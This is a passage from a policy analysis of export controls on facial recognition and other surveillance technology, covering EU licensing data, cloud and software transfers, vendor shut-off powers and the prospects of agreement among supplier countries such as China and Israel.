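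The seven states are therefore a poor sample of European trade, and the study can't show how often EU governments license harmful exports. It is better evidence of how officials handled exports to particular countries. Human Rights Watch focused on Azerbaijan and Rwanda because researchers had already documented a good deal of surveillance and repression there.

Bulgaria's data covered licences granted, not just applications, so the researchers could match products to countries more closely. In 2022 Bulgaria licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan. Security researchers had already documented Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists and civil society. The Bulgarian economy minister replied that Bulgaria does not allow exports that contradict its human rights commitments, and that the ministry has "zero tolerance for abuses". The ministry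 would not discuss the Azerbaijani case, citing commercial secrecy.

A second set of documents followed in June. Human Rights Watch (2026) obtained Bulgarian licensing records from 2018 to 2023 for Circles, a company that sells phone interception and tracking systems. The licences covered 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, El Salvador, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The customers included intelligence services, police, armed forces and private companies. The researchers checked the records by examining the files' metadata and comparing the export codes with those in the ministry's data.

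Human Rights Watch does not know whether Circles used these licences, and the company did not reply to its questions. The May study describes the 2022 Azerbaijani licence as an export, but a licence does not prove that an export took place. The uncertainty matters little for judging the officials, because they approved the sale even if the company never delivered.

The researchers concluded that Poland must have licensed an interception system for Rwanda in 2023, because Polish data for that year listed Rwanda as a destination, showed applications only for interception systems and recorded no refusals. Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017, according to Human Rights Watch. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies assess the human rights risk of each export and that in these cases "no such risk was identified". The data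 does not name the Rwandan buyer, which might have no part in repression, but the ministry did not say so.

Sweden supplied only one of the four spreadsheets that states are supposed to fill in for each year. It reported no applications for surveillance items in 2023 and withheld the figures for 2022. Yet trade records show that the Swedish company MSAB exported tools for extracting data from phones, including to India every year from 2023. The tools can get past a phone's passcode and encryption and copy its messages, photos and location history. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had used them against dissidents.

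The Swedish inspectorate explained that some of these tools fall outside the EU definition because their makers did not specially design them for covert surveillance. Police usually seize a phone before extracting its data, so the owner often knows they have it. Sweden may still have licensed the tools as information-security products, which the EU counts under another heading. This reasoning matters for facial recognition, because a police force that searches video from visible cameras can make the same argument. It also helps explain why Mulassano reported no applications for forensic tools anywhere in the EU, since one of the main makers is Swedish.

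### The dispute over reporting

Human Rights Watch had to work by elimination because the annual report lists products and destinations separately. The report gives the number of applications that concerned interception systems and the countries that appeared in applications of any kind, but not which products were meant for which countries or which destinations the authorities approved.

The regulation requires the annual report to give the number of applications for each type of item, the states and destinations involved, and the decisions. Human Rights Watch reads this as a duty to present the facts together, and quotes members of the European Parliament who expected journalists and campaigners to use them to monitor exports. But under the Council of the EU's *Guidelines setting out the methodology for data gathering and processing* (2024), which the Commission also adopted, states report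 products and destinations in separate tables, and the EU publishes decisions only as a total.

According to the guidelines, combining the tables could reveal confidential information about exporters and undercut a state that refuses a sale. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that only a few companies were exporting such items, so readers might identify them. That could happen in a country with one or two manufacturers. But the regulation does not require states to name companies, and exporters' names are not always secret. Bulgaria's ministry lists Circles on its website as a licensed exporter.

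The argument about undercutting applies mainly to refusals, because a competitor could use a published refusal to find a customer. It does not explain why the EU hides granted licences. The EU could publish one table of granted licences by product and destination without saying which state issued them. The table would still identify a company that was the only European maker of a product, but it would show whether European interception systems were going to Rwanda. Representatives of the licensing authorities wrote the guidelines in a group chaired by the Commission, so they helped decide how much the public would see of their own authorities' decisions.

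The European Commission opened an evaluation of the whole regulation in June 2026, according to its *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The public could comment until 15 October. Human Rights Watch wants the EU to publish each application's exporter, end user, destination and value, along with the decision and the reasons for it. It also wants companies to carry out and publish a thorough risk assessment.

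Companies will probably ask for the opposite. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment says the evaluation covers competitiveness, innovation and administrative burden, as well as the controls' effectiveness. A company with a single government customer has a reason to resist publication of its sales. The Commission must report its main findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which would have to agree to any change to the regulation itself.

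### Signs that licensing has become a formality

The Polish ministry replied that it had found no risk that Rwanda would use the goods to violate human rights. It did not acknowledge Rwanda's record and explain that the particular buyer or the licence conditions made the risk acceptable. Either the ministry had information about the buyer that it did not share, or its assessment gave little weight to Rwanda's record.

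The Circles licences suggest the same thing. Each was valid for one year, so officials had to decide again whenever the company wanted to continue. The records cover 2018 to 2023, including the first years of the new EU regulation, which took effect in September 2021 and put more emphasis on human rights than the old one. Zach Campbell, who wrote the May study, urged governments to stop "rubber-stamping" such exports. The records do not include the officials' reasoning, so they may have assessed the applications seriously, but an assessment that approved interception systems for Azerbaijan and Bahrain would be hard to defend.

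There is also little sign that anyone checks whether buyers keep to licence conditions, and a condition that no one inspects is no more effective than a signed promise. The Commission's report for 2024 lists 415 full-time staff, 1,353 compliance audits, 270 infringements and 144 penalties across all dual-use controls. Compliance audits examine exporters, and the report gives no figures for visits to foreign buyers, licences that states suspended after reports of abuse, or licences that carried conditions at all.

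The Commission told Human Rights Watch that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions, and several member states refused to disclose theirs, citing trade secrets, security or foreign relations. A national audit office or a parliamentary committee with access to confidential files could find out more than campaigners have. It could sample granted licences and check for evidence that an official had questioned the buyer, consulted an embassy or changed the terms of the sale.

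## Covering software, cloud services and technical help

Nothing the police would buy in the hypothetical sale has to pass through customs. The company could send the program as a download, or keep it on a server and let the police log in. It could also set up a free model for them and charge only for its engineers' time. Export law controls some of these arrangements more tightly than others, and the seller can often choose the one with the fewest controls.

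### Downloads

Sending controlled software abroad electronically is an export under both US and EU law. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any "transmission out of the United States". The EU's dual-use regulation also covers making software available electronically to people outside the EU, so a company probably exports a program as soon as it gives a ministry outside the EU a login for the download page.

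The American rule on sharing controlled know-how with foreign colleagues in the same office also covers source code, though a firm may let those colleagues run the finished program. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a person who uses "access information", such as a password, to make controlled technology or software available to someone else needs the same permission as they would to send it.

These definitions matter only if the software is controlled, and facial recognition is on neither list. Britain can still cover some of it through its military end-use control, which it widened in 2022 to unlisted items for police, security services and their contractors in embargoed destinations. It also added China to those destinations. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann (2026), for their *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, that the authorities had used the control on several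 kinds of surveillance technology. Like the withdrawn American proposal on foreign police, the control depends on who the buyer is, so nobody has to prove that the maker designed the program for covert surveillance. Article 5 of the EU regulation does require that proof, and Bromley and Brockmann knew of no case in which a member state or a company had used the article.

Enforcement is harder than for goods because the evidence of a download is in server logs, emails and invoices, all held by the exporter. SIPRI warns that authorities need digital forensics skills that poorer states may lack. An auditor might do better to start with the vendor's list of licence keys, which shows who activated the program and when, and compare it with the export licences.

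### Published code

Neither system controls software that is already public. The American exclusion is in *§ 734.7 Published* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It covers software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting a file on an open website is enough to qualify. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* applies this exclusion to the projects the foundation hosts.

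The EU's control list has a similar exemption for software "in the public domain". Copyrighted software can qualify, so a face model that its developers offer free for research only would be exempt. The exemption applies only to the list, so a lawyer could argue that the catch-all in Article 5 still covers published code. But the catch-all requires evidence of an abusive purpose, and a developer who posts a file for everyone has no particular buyer in mind.

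To control open face models, a government would therefore have to narrow the exclusion as well as write a list entry. The United States has done this for guns, where a file that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm remains controlled even after someone has posted it online. A similar exception for face models would bind people who upload them from the United States. It would not affect copies already on computers around the world or developers in China.

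A vendor can't easily use the exclusion to escape control, because it would have to publish its product, making it available to competitors. If it trains a free model further and sells the result privately, the new version isn't published and a list entry could cover it. The same is true of the software that links the model to a population register.

### How the control on encryption software fell

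The United States once tried to control software that anyone could copy. Until the end of 1996 it treated strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether this was an illegal export, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone.

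The US export control on encryption software did not cover print, which made it look absurd. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a textbook containing the source code of several encryption programs, but not a disk with the same code on it. The following year MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program legally outside the United States.

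Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A district court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. A panel of the federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the courts never finally settled the question.

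Trade probably mattered more than the lawsuit. Ruohonen and Kimppa describe how the EU abolished its internal controls on encryption in 2000 and the Clinton administration then did the same for exports to EU members and some other Western countries. American companies would otherwise have lost sales to European ones. In October 2000 a rule in the Federal Register (2000) was meant to lift controls on encryption software that was available to the public without charge. BIS's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) went further, removing more of the compiled programs from the bureau's jurisdiction. The bureau reasoned, in a passage reprinted by Visual Compliance (2011), that any user could already download them, so the change would have "no effect on export control policy".

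Governments kept their controls on encryption products that companies sell. In the United States, BIS still treats posting controlled encryption software on a website that foreigners can reach as an export, unless the owner takes precautions. Publishing the source code avoids this if the publisher meets BIS's conditions, which can include notifying the government. According to the European Commission, EU states approved individual licences worth €5.5 billion for information security and code-breaking products in 2024, or 16% of the total by value.

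A control on facial recognition would probably be divided in the same way, covering commercial products but not free models. It would face less opposition, since banks and online shops could not do business without encryption, while few companies depend on selling crowd scanners abroad. But if an American control covered published face models, their developers could make Bernstein's argument in court again.

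### Cloud services

Some companies sell facial recognition as a service, where the program stays on a server and the police use it through a browser. In February 2025 Kolja Brockmann and Lauriane Héau of SIPRI set out which steps in such a sale might count as exports. The vendor uploads the program to a server, which may belong to another company, and gives the customer access. The server's owner may also be able to open the program for maintenance. The customer then downloads the data the program produces.

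Suppose a vendor uploads controlled face-matching software to a rented server in Singapore and opens an account for police in Central Asia. A German vendor needs a licence for the upload because the server is outside the EU, and it may need another to give the police access. If the server were in Frankfurt, only giving the police access could require a licence. For a Dutch or British vendor, the authority gives much more weight to where the police are when they log in than to where the server is.

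The American position is more lenient. The United States has indicated that giving access is not in itself an export if strong end-to-end encryption keeps the cloud company and its staff out of the software. This does not apply if the customer is on the Entity List or the server is in a country under an arms embargo. The encryption test protects the software from theft, but it does not affect what the police do with the results. Brockmann and Héau similarly argue that relying on encryption could mean paying less attention to who uses the software and for what.

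Export law does not fit hosted face matching well because the matching software stays on the provider's servers. Police in another country send a photograph and get back a name, which is neither software nor technology in the legal sense. An authority that licenses only the movement of the program could find that no controlled item had crossed a border, even if the police had used the service to identify everyone at a march.

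The EU has not agreed on an answer. Its member states discussed the definition of "exporter" and the rules on intangible transfers throughout 2024, and in early 2026 an expert group was still working on guidelines. In the meantime, a company with offices in several countries can choose the country whose interpretation suits it best. The trade group DIGITALEUROPE asks for a common definition in *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) because the differences cost its members time and money. Campaigners want one to close the gaps. Officials don't know how large those gaps are. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, recommended that the EU find out whether companies offer surveillance tools this way at all.

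### American rules on remote access

The United States has done most to control remote access to AI chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop customers from getting round limits on shipping chips by renting them in other countries.

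The rule would have almost no effect on facial recognition. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies only to access above a total processing performance of 12 million. The imaginary city with 1,000 cameras needs about 4,300, so a data centre could serve more than 1,000 such cities without reaching the limit, even if its chips ran at less than half their rated speed. The rule also licenses the chips, not the service that runs on them.

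The same rule removed the control list entry for AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The entry, which BIS had not enforced since May 2025, covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is over a million times the computation needed to train a good face model, so removing the entry changes nothing for surveillance AI.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the department decides that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The United States has long counted human rights as part of foreign policy in its crime controls, so a future administration could use this power against hosted face matching. It would first have to make facial recognition a controlled item.

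The bill's supporters have a different aim. The House committee on competition with China praised it as a way to keep adversaries from reaching AI chips through the cloud, in a statement quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in the Senate Banking Committee in August. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

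### Technical help

An engineer can greatly improve a police system without sending any software. In Geradts' test, changing one setting let the commercial system find most of the faces it had been missing, and a vendor could explain that change in a phone call.

The Wassenaar and EU lists cover some technical help. Bromley and Brockmann explain that controlled technology includes training, consulting and working knowledge needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Routine technical support is exempt. Since facial recognition isn't listed, teaching a police force to tune it isn't controlled either.

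The EU regulation has a separate article on technical assistance, which covers repairs, maintenance, training and advice, including by telephone. It applies only to listed items that may serve weapons programmes or, in embargoed countries, military uses. Member states may extend it to unlisted items, but internal repression is not among the purposes that trigger it. An official can therefore require a licence for surveillance software under Article 5 but has no EU-wide power to require one for help with installing or running it.

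Germany closed part of this gap in 2015 by adding a national control on technical support for surveillance tools that companies had already exported. This is the most useful model for facial recognition because it covers the years after delivery, when the buyer still needs help and the authority knows more about how the police behave. One government official told Bromley and Brockmann that export controls are poorly suited to services and that states might regulate services better in other ways. Switzerland, for example, has a licensing law for private security services that its companies provide abroad.

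The United States can also regulate its own people. It already restricts their work for foreign weapons programmes and for military intelligence bodies in certain countries, even if no American product is involved. The restriction applies to citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. The EU's rule on technical assistance depends on where the provider lives or has its business, so it does not cover a French engineer who moves to Dubai and joins a surveillance company there. BIS's 2024 draft would have extended the American restriction to work for some foreign police.

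Controls on people who give technical help are hard to enforce because a video call leaves little evidence. They work better on companies than on individuals because companies invoice for support, keep travel records, and have staff who may report violations. They are also the riskiest controls to write broadly. A rule against helping foreign police with face recognition could cover an academic who answers an emailed question about published code, so it should exempt public information, as the EU's article does.

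### What a vendor can still switch off

A vendor often keeps some control over a system after the sale. Its software may need a licence key, a code that unlocks the program for a set period or number of cameras. If the key expires every year, the vendor can end the system's use by not renewing it, which it can't do with a permanent key. As with other built-in limits, the buyer's engineers may be able to bypass the check.

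Updates are a weaker form of pressure, because the old version usually keeps running. In American law, the exception in the eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* also lets exporters supply bug fixes without applying for a licence, as long as the fixes add no new functions. Anyone writing a control-list entry for facial recognition should decide whether the exception covers police systems. If it does, the licensing authority will lose most of its opportunities to review the customer.

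A vendor that runs the matching on its own server can stop all searches immediately. It can also see how many searches each officer makes, unless the contract prevents this. Companies have ended service in response to evidence of abuse. In February 2025 Cellebrite, an Israeli maker of phone extraction tools, stopped some Serbian customers from using its products. Amnesty International had reported two months earlier that Serbian authorities had used them on the phones of journalists and activists.

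Revoking an export licence stops only further supplies, unless a condition of the licence obliges the vendor to disable what it has already delivered. Officials can write such conditions. American licences for AI chips sold to China already require the buyer to screen its remote users and block prohibited ones, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A licence for police software could require a key that expires every year, which the vendor could renew only with the authority's approval.

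### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-known withdrawal of a cloud service from a security agency involved general-purpose storage and AI, not facial recognition. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The collection held up to 8,000 terabytes, most of it in a data centre in the Netherlands.

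Microsoft opened its second review that year, after the first had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including storage and AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and emails, and had not read the customer's files.

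Microsoft's decision ended one unit's use of certain services and showed that a large supplier was willing to act against the military of a friendly state. The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including its cybersecurity work. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before the cut-off, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The withdrawal probably delayed the unit and cost it some money, but there is little reason to think it stopped the surveillance.

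No export authority was involved in this. Ordinary cloud storage is not on a control list, so even the Dutch approach, which looks at where the user is, would not have required a licence. Microsoft relied on its contract and acted under pressure from journalists and its own employees. It had missed the abuse earlier because a company that promises not to look at its customers' data can see little of what they do with it.

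The unit needed a cloud company because it wanted to keep recordings of a vast number of calls. Face templates for ten million people would take up about 1/400,000 as much space as those recordings, so a police force can keep them in its own building. Whether the force can continue matching faces after a vendor leaves depends mostly on how it bought the system.

| How the police run the system | What the vendor can stop | What keeps working |
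|---|---|---|
| Searches on the vendor's server | All searches, immediately | Cameras, recordings and saved results |
| Program on police servers, with a key that expires | Searches, from the expiry date | Everything, if engineers defeat the key |
| Program on police servers, with a permanent key | Updates and support | Everything, until new cameras or operating systems cause faults |
| Face matching on chips inside the cameras | Updates and any linked online service | Matching against the lists stored in the camera |
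| Free model and local engineers | Paid help | Everything |

The buyers that most need watching have good reason to avoid the first two arrangements. A security ministry doesn't want a foreign company to see whom it is looking for. If Georgia's government is right that Russia can't reach its data through Polyface, Papillon probably can't switch the system off from Moscow either. Russian police have kept using facial recognition since many Western suppliers left in 2022. A licensing authority therefore has the most influence before the contract is signed, when it can still refuse a sale that includes a permanent key.

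## Getting other supplier countries to apply the same rule

A ministry that one government turns away can buy from a company in another country, so a refusal achieves most when the other suppliers' governments refuse too. Companies in China, Russia, Israel, Japan, the United States and several EU states sell face-matching software to police, and no agreement binds all of these countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement includes most of them, so it is the obvious place to seek one.

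### Why Wassenaar is unlikely to list facial recognition

Any one of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members could block an entry for facial recognition on its export control list. Russia, whose companies sell the software, has reportedly blocked entries for other new technologies since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

An agreement would be hard to reach even without Russia, because some members use the technology against the people a control-list entry would protect. In 2025 Hungary changed its law so that police could use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including the Budapest Pride march. A government that does this has little reason to support a control based on the right to protest.

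The arrangement's own criteria also count against a proposal. A dual-use item should be a major or key element of military capability, and members consider whether they can describe it clearly, whether they can control its export in practice, and whether countries outside the group sell it. Members could probably describe crowd-scanning software clearly, but its export would be hard to control because any supplier can send it as a download, and China sells it from outside the group. The guideline against listing general commercial items is another obstacle.

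A government that still wanted to try would do best to stress military use. In 2023 the US military reportedly hired RealNetworks to put its facial recognition software on small drones. Ukraine's forces have used software from the American company Clearview AI to identify dead Russian soldiers, and the Israeli army has reportedly used similar tools in Gaza to identify people in crowds. But the munitions list can already cover software specially developed for a listed weapon, and members encourage one another to control unlisted items for military use in countries under an arms embargo. A new entry on military facial recognition would add little and would not cover police use.

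### What China controls

China matters most among the countries outside Wassenaar, and trade data suggest that it is the leading exporter of facial recognition. It has its own extensive export control system. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the system's three main documents are two dual-use lists and a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted.

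China's export controls serve its own security and industry. The 2020 export control law has a catch-all for unlisted items that may endanger national security, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or help terrorists, but it does not include repression by a foreign government as a ground. China can restrict cheap mass-market goods. Since September 2023 it has forbidden exports of any civilian drone for military use, even models too simple for its control list. A similar rule for cameras and police would be no harder to write, but the Chinese government would have to support it.

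A new Chinese proposal might look like an opening to get China to apply the same rule. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The commerce and science ministries' announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (MOFCOM, 2026), sorts them into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment.

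The published examples concern hacking and the protection of Chinese technology. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists large models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defence or core government work. Neither the announcement nor the commerce ministry's published explanation mentions surveillance or facial recognition.

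An entry for a type of recognition technology could still fit under "information processing", but the exemptions would leave most sales to police uncontrolled. The commerce ministry said that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies, in answers reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). A camera that matches faces on its own chip is such a product. Technology that is already public is also exempt, and that includes free models.

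Hosted services are also exempt. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote a Commerce Ministry spokesperson as saying that the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. The controls would cover installing a restricted large model on a customer's servers abroad, but not selling access through a website, an app or a programming interface, or putting a slimmed-down version on a local device.

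The draft is therefore most relevant to surveillance when a foreign security ministry wants to run a powerful Chinese language model on its own servers, perhaps to write case files on suspects. The Chinese supplier might need permission to install it. Officials would probably ask whether the model's technology could leak, but the rules give them no reason to ask who the suspects are. The Chinese ministry also promised easier exports for capacity-building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, so friendly governments may face less scrutiny.

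Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies exporting a listed technology from China must register the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. A European licensing officer would ask for much the same information. It will help the Chinese ministry find out which technologies are leaving the country, but foreign governments worried about their use against protesters cannot see it.

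### What Israel controls

Israel is also outside Wassenaar but follows its lists more closely. Its defence ministry licenses exports of military and surveillance technology. Korzak finds that Israeli law has generally adopted similar controls, but that its controls on intrusion software are looser than the ones Wassenaar members agreed in 2013. The Wassenaar list also has no entry for facial recognition, so copying it leaves out a technology that Israeli companies such as Corsight AI and Oosto sell to security and commercial customers.

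Outside pressure has changed Israeli policy on spyware. In 2021 journalists and campaigners reported that governments had used Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO, against reporters and politicians. That November, the Israeli press reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, with Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among those dropped. In December the ministry tightened the declaration that buyers sign, limiting use to fighting terrorism and serious crime.

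Israel could make this change quickly because its defence ministry can decide which countries a company may approach. It could reverse the change just as quickly, and it publishes too little about its licences for outsiders to check. Getting Israel to do the same for facial recognition would be harder. The Israeli army uses the technology on Palestinians at checkpoints, so the government is unlikely to accept that it is too dangerous to sell to another country's police.

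### Agreements between willing governments

Governments that cannot get new controls adopted at Wassenaar have begun to act in smaller groups. The most binding example is the EU, which added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other items to its control list in November 2025. EU law lets the European Commission update the list to match commitments that member states have accepted in the international export control groups. The Commission reasoned that member states had accepted these controls, even though certain Wassenaar members had blocked their formal adoption.

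The change applies directly in all 27 member states, and it partly replaced the separate national lists that Spain, France, the Netherlands and others had drawn up while they waited. Facial recognition could not be added the same way today, because the governments concerned have never agreed on a text for it, as they had for the items Russia blocked. They would have to negotiate one first, at Wassenaar or somewhere else.

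The EU has another route that needs no outside agreement. A member state can put an unlisted item on its own national list for human rights reasons. Once it publishes the entry, an authority in another member state can rely on it to require a licence, if that authority tells the exporter that the item may be meant for a use that raises human rights or public security concerns. The Netherlands could therefore list crowd-scanning software, and Spain could use the Dutch entry to stop a particular sale. Spain would not have to show that the software's makers designed it for covert surveillance, which is the hardest part of Article 5 to prove. However, Spain would still be free to let the sale go ahead.

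A US rule from September 2024 rewards countries that adopt equivalent controls on certain quantum and chipmaking items by letting American companies send them those items without a licence. This incentive works when companies in the partner country want to buy the American product. It would be weaker for face-matching software, because companies there mostly want to sell the software themselves.

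The largest of the new groups formed after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when 39 governments agreed to put similar export controls on Russia and Belarus. They are the United States, the 27 EU states and 11 others, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan. Each applies the controls under its own law, and the United States exempts members from some of its rules that cover foreign-made goods. Russia still obtained a great deal of the restricted equipment through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Gulf, usually at a higher price.

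The coalition that restricted exports to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine would be hard to copy. Its members were responding to a war, and they could tell customs officers which tariff codes mattered most. No single event has alarmed as many governments about facial recognition, and software has no tariff code. Still, the coalition's experience suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on a short list of police forces to restrict than on a definition of the product.

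In March 2023 the United States and about two dozen other governments endorsed a voluntary code of conduct on export controls and human rights at the second Summit for Democracy. They promised to consider human rights when they license dual-use items, share information about risks, consult companies and campaigners, and encourage due diligence. The code does not oblige anyone to list a product or refuse a sale. Bulgaria was among the endorsers, and the Circles licences that Human Rights Watch obtained run from 2018 into 2023.

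France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools. It includes companies and campaigners as well as states. In April 2025, more than 20 governments backed a code of practice for states, which covers their own purchase and use of spyware as well as exports. The code's coverage of purchase and use matters because several EU governments were reportedly customers of NSO themselves, as Korzak notes. Israel, the most important spyware supplier, did not sign at the launch of either the process or the code.

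Neither code requires governments to publish their decisions, so it is hard to identify a licence that either has changed. The codes might still help governments reach a firmer agreement, because officials who meet regularly can agree on a definition before anyone has to vote on it. The dispute over intrusion software showed how much trouble that might save. The Pall Mall group could do this only if it widened its subject beyond hacking tools, since face-matching software does not break into devices.

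The governments also want controls for different reasons. Korzak attributes American export reforms since 2018 mainly to competition with China, and European ones more to human rights. Washington might therefore join a control on crowd scanners to restrict Chinese suppliers, which an export control can't do, and lose interest when it had to restrict American suppliers instead.

### Companies that move

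An agreement that leaves out a few countries also lets companies move to those countries to avoid the rule. Korzak notes that some observers of the spyware trade call this jurisdictional arbitrage.

Inside the EU, a company may not need to move any staff to come under a different authority. The exporter is generally the company that holds the contract with the foreign buyer and decides to send the item, and it applies to the authority of the country where it is established. A group with subsidiaries in several member states can therefore choose which authority judges the sale by choosing which subsidiary signs the contract. For example, a Danish company that only suspects its product will be used for repression has to tell its authority, but its German subsidiary doesn't. The Danish company can send software that isn't on the control list to that subsidiary without a licence.

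Spyware companies have operated from several EU countries, all covered by the same EU export regulation. NSO has said that it exports from Bulgaria and Cyprus as well as Israel. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer who founded Circles, later ran a surveillance business in Cyprus. In 2019 he showed a journalist a van full of interception equipment, and the Cypriot police opened an investigation. His next company, Intellexa, set up in Greece, and the Greek government later confirmed that it had licensed a sale of Intellexa's Predator spyware to Madagascar.

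Some companies also leave countries that tighten their rules. Several Israeli founders have opened spyware or hacking companies in Barcelona in the past few years. Israel's shorter list of approved customers may be one reason, but so may taxes, the cost of living and the weather. There is no comparable record for facial recognition companies because they have faced hardly any controls.

Putting crowd-scanning software on the EU export control list would make it harder for companies to avoid the rule by moving abroad. Sending the source code from Paris to a new office in Dubai would be an export, which the French authority could refuse. The engineers could still emigrate and rewrite the program. That would take longer than copying it, but probably not years, because so much face-matching code is free.

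### "If we don't sell it, China will"

Exporters' main objection to acting without China is that refusing a sale only changes which supplier gets it. American regulations call this foreign availability, although they apply the concept to national security controls. It exists when a product of comparable quality is actually available from a non-American source in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. Face-matching software easily meets that test, because Chinese developers make some of the best, and Chinese companies will also sell the cameras, servers and installation.

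The argument is also political. A camera network brings years of maintenance contracts, and the supplier may gain access to data and influence over the ministry. If a European company withdraws, the police lose a supplier that might have insisted on search logs, and China gains a client. Cellebrite cut off some Serbian customers, but only after outsiders published evidence of abuse.

A buyer refused by one country can usually find face matching software that is good enough in another. Spyware and tools that open locked phones are harder to replace because fewer companies can provide them, and these products stop working when phone makers repair the flaws they use. Spyware buyers therefore need a steady supply of newly discovered flaws.

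Maintenance and delay are better replies for face matching. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a police force would have used a system for T months, the chance that it finds a substitute after a refusal is s, and finding and installing the substitute takes d months. The expected time without the system is then:

(1 − s) × T + s × d

If T is 60 months, s is 90% and d is six months, the police lose an average of 6 + 5.4 = 11.4 months because of the refusal. Even if a substitute were certain (s = 100%), they would lose six months. These numbers are invented, and a ministry that already has a Chinese bid might lose only a few weeks. But the exporters' objection is based only on s, and in this example nearly half of the effect comes from d.

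The effect of a European refusal depends partly on price and financing. Chinese vendors are often cheaper, and Chinese state banks have lent money for surveillance projects. Chinese loans helped pay for Ecuador's ECU-911, a Chinese-built system that combines emergency calls with a national camera network. A government that needs such a loan was probably never going to buy from Europe, so a European refusal neither protects anyone there nor gives China an extra sale. A government with its own money can choose more freely, and it is worse off if a refusal removes the cheaper or better bid.

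Some buyers also don't want Chinese equipment. India, for example, has introduced security tests for internet-connected cameras that check where the main chips come from, and Chinese makers have struggled to qualify. If European, American, Israeli and Japanese suppliers refused to sell, it would matter much more to an Indian police force than to one in Central Asia. Officials should therefore judge foreign availability for each buyer by looking at who bid for the contract and who has supplied the same police before.

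The remaining reply is that a government is responsible for the exports it permits, even if the buyer would otherwise go to another seller. The EU already accepts this for electric shock belts, whose export it bans even though companies elsewhere make shock equipment. Few people would defend selling the belts by arguing that a Chinese factory would otherwise fill the order. Face search software is a harder case because it has lawful uses, so this reply is convincing only where there is good evidence that the particular buyer would abuse it. In those cases, a refusal may achieve less if the buyer can get similar software abroad, but that doesn't justify approving the sale.

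### Whose agreement would matter

The smallest useful group of countries differs by product. The groups in the table are judgements based on where the main suppliers are, and they assume that the aim is to delay or deny sales. A government that only wants to keep its own companies out of the abuse can act without other countries' agreement.

| Product | Smallest group that would matter | What its agreement could achieve |
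|---|---|---|
| Cameras, with or without recognition chips | China | Without China, almost nothing |
| Face matching for police, including links to registers | EU states, the United States, Israel and Japan | Delay for most buyers, and possibly denial for those that reject Chinese and Russian suppliers; denial for everyone else would also need China and Russia |
| Searches of the largest private face database | The United States | Immediate loss of the service; smaller databases elsewhere would remain |
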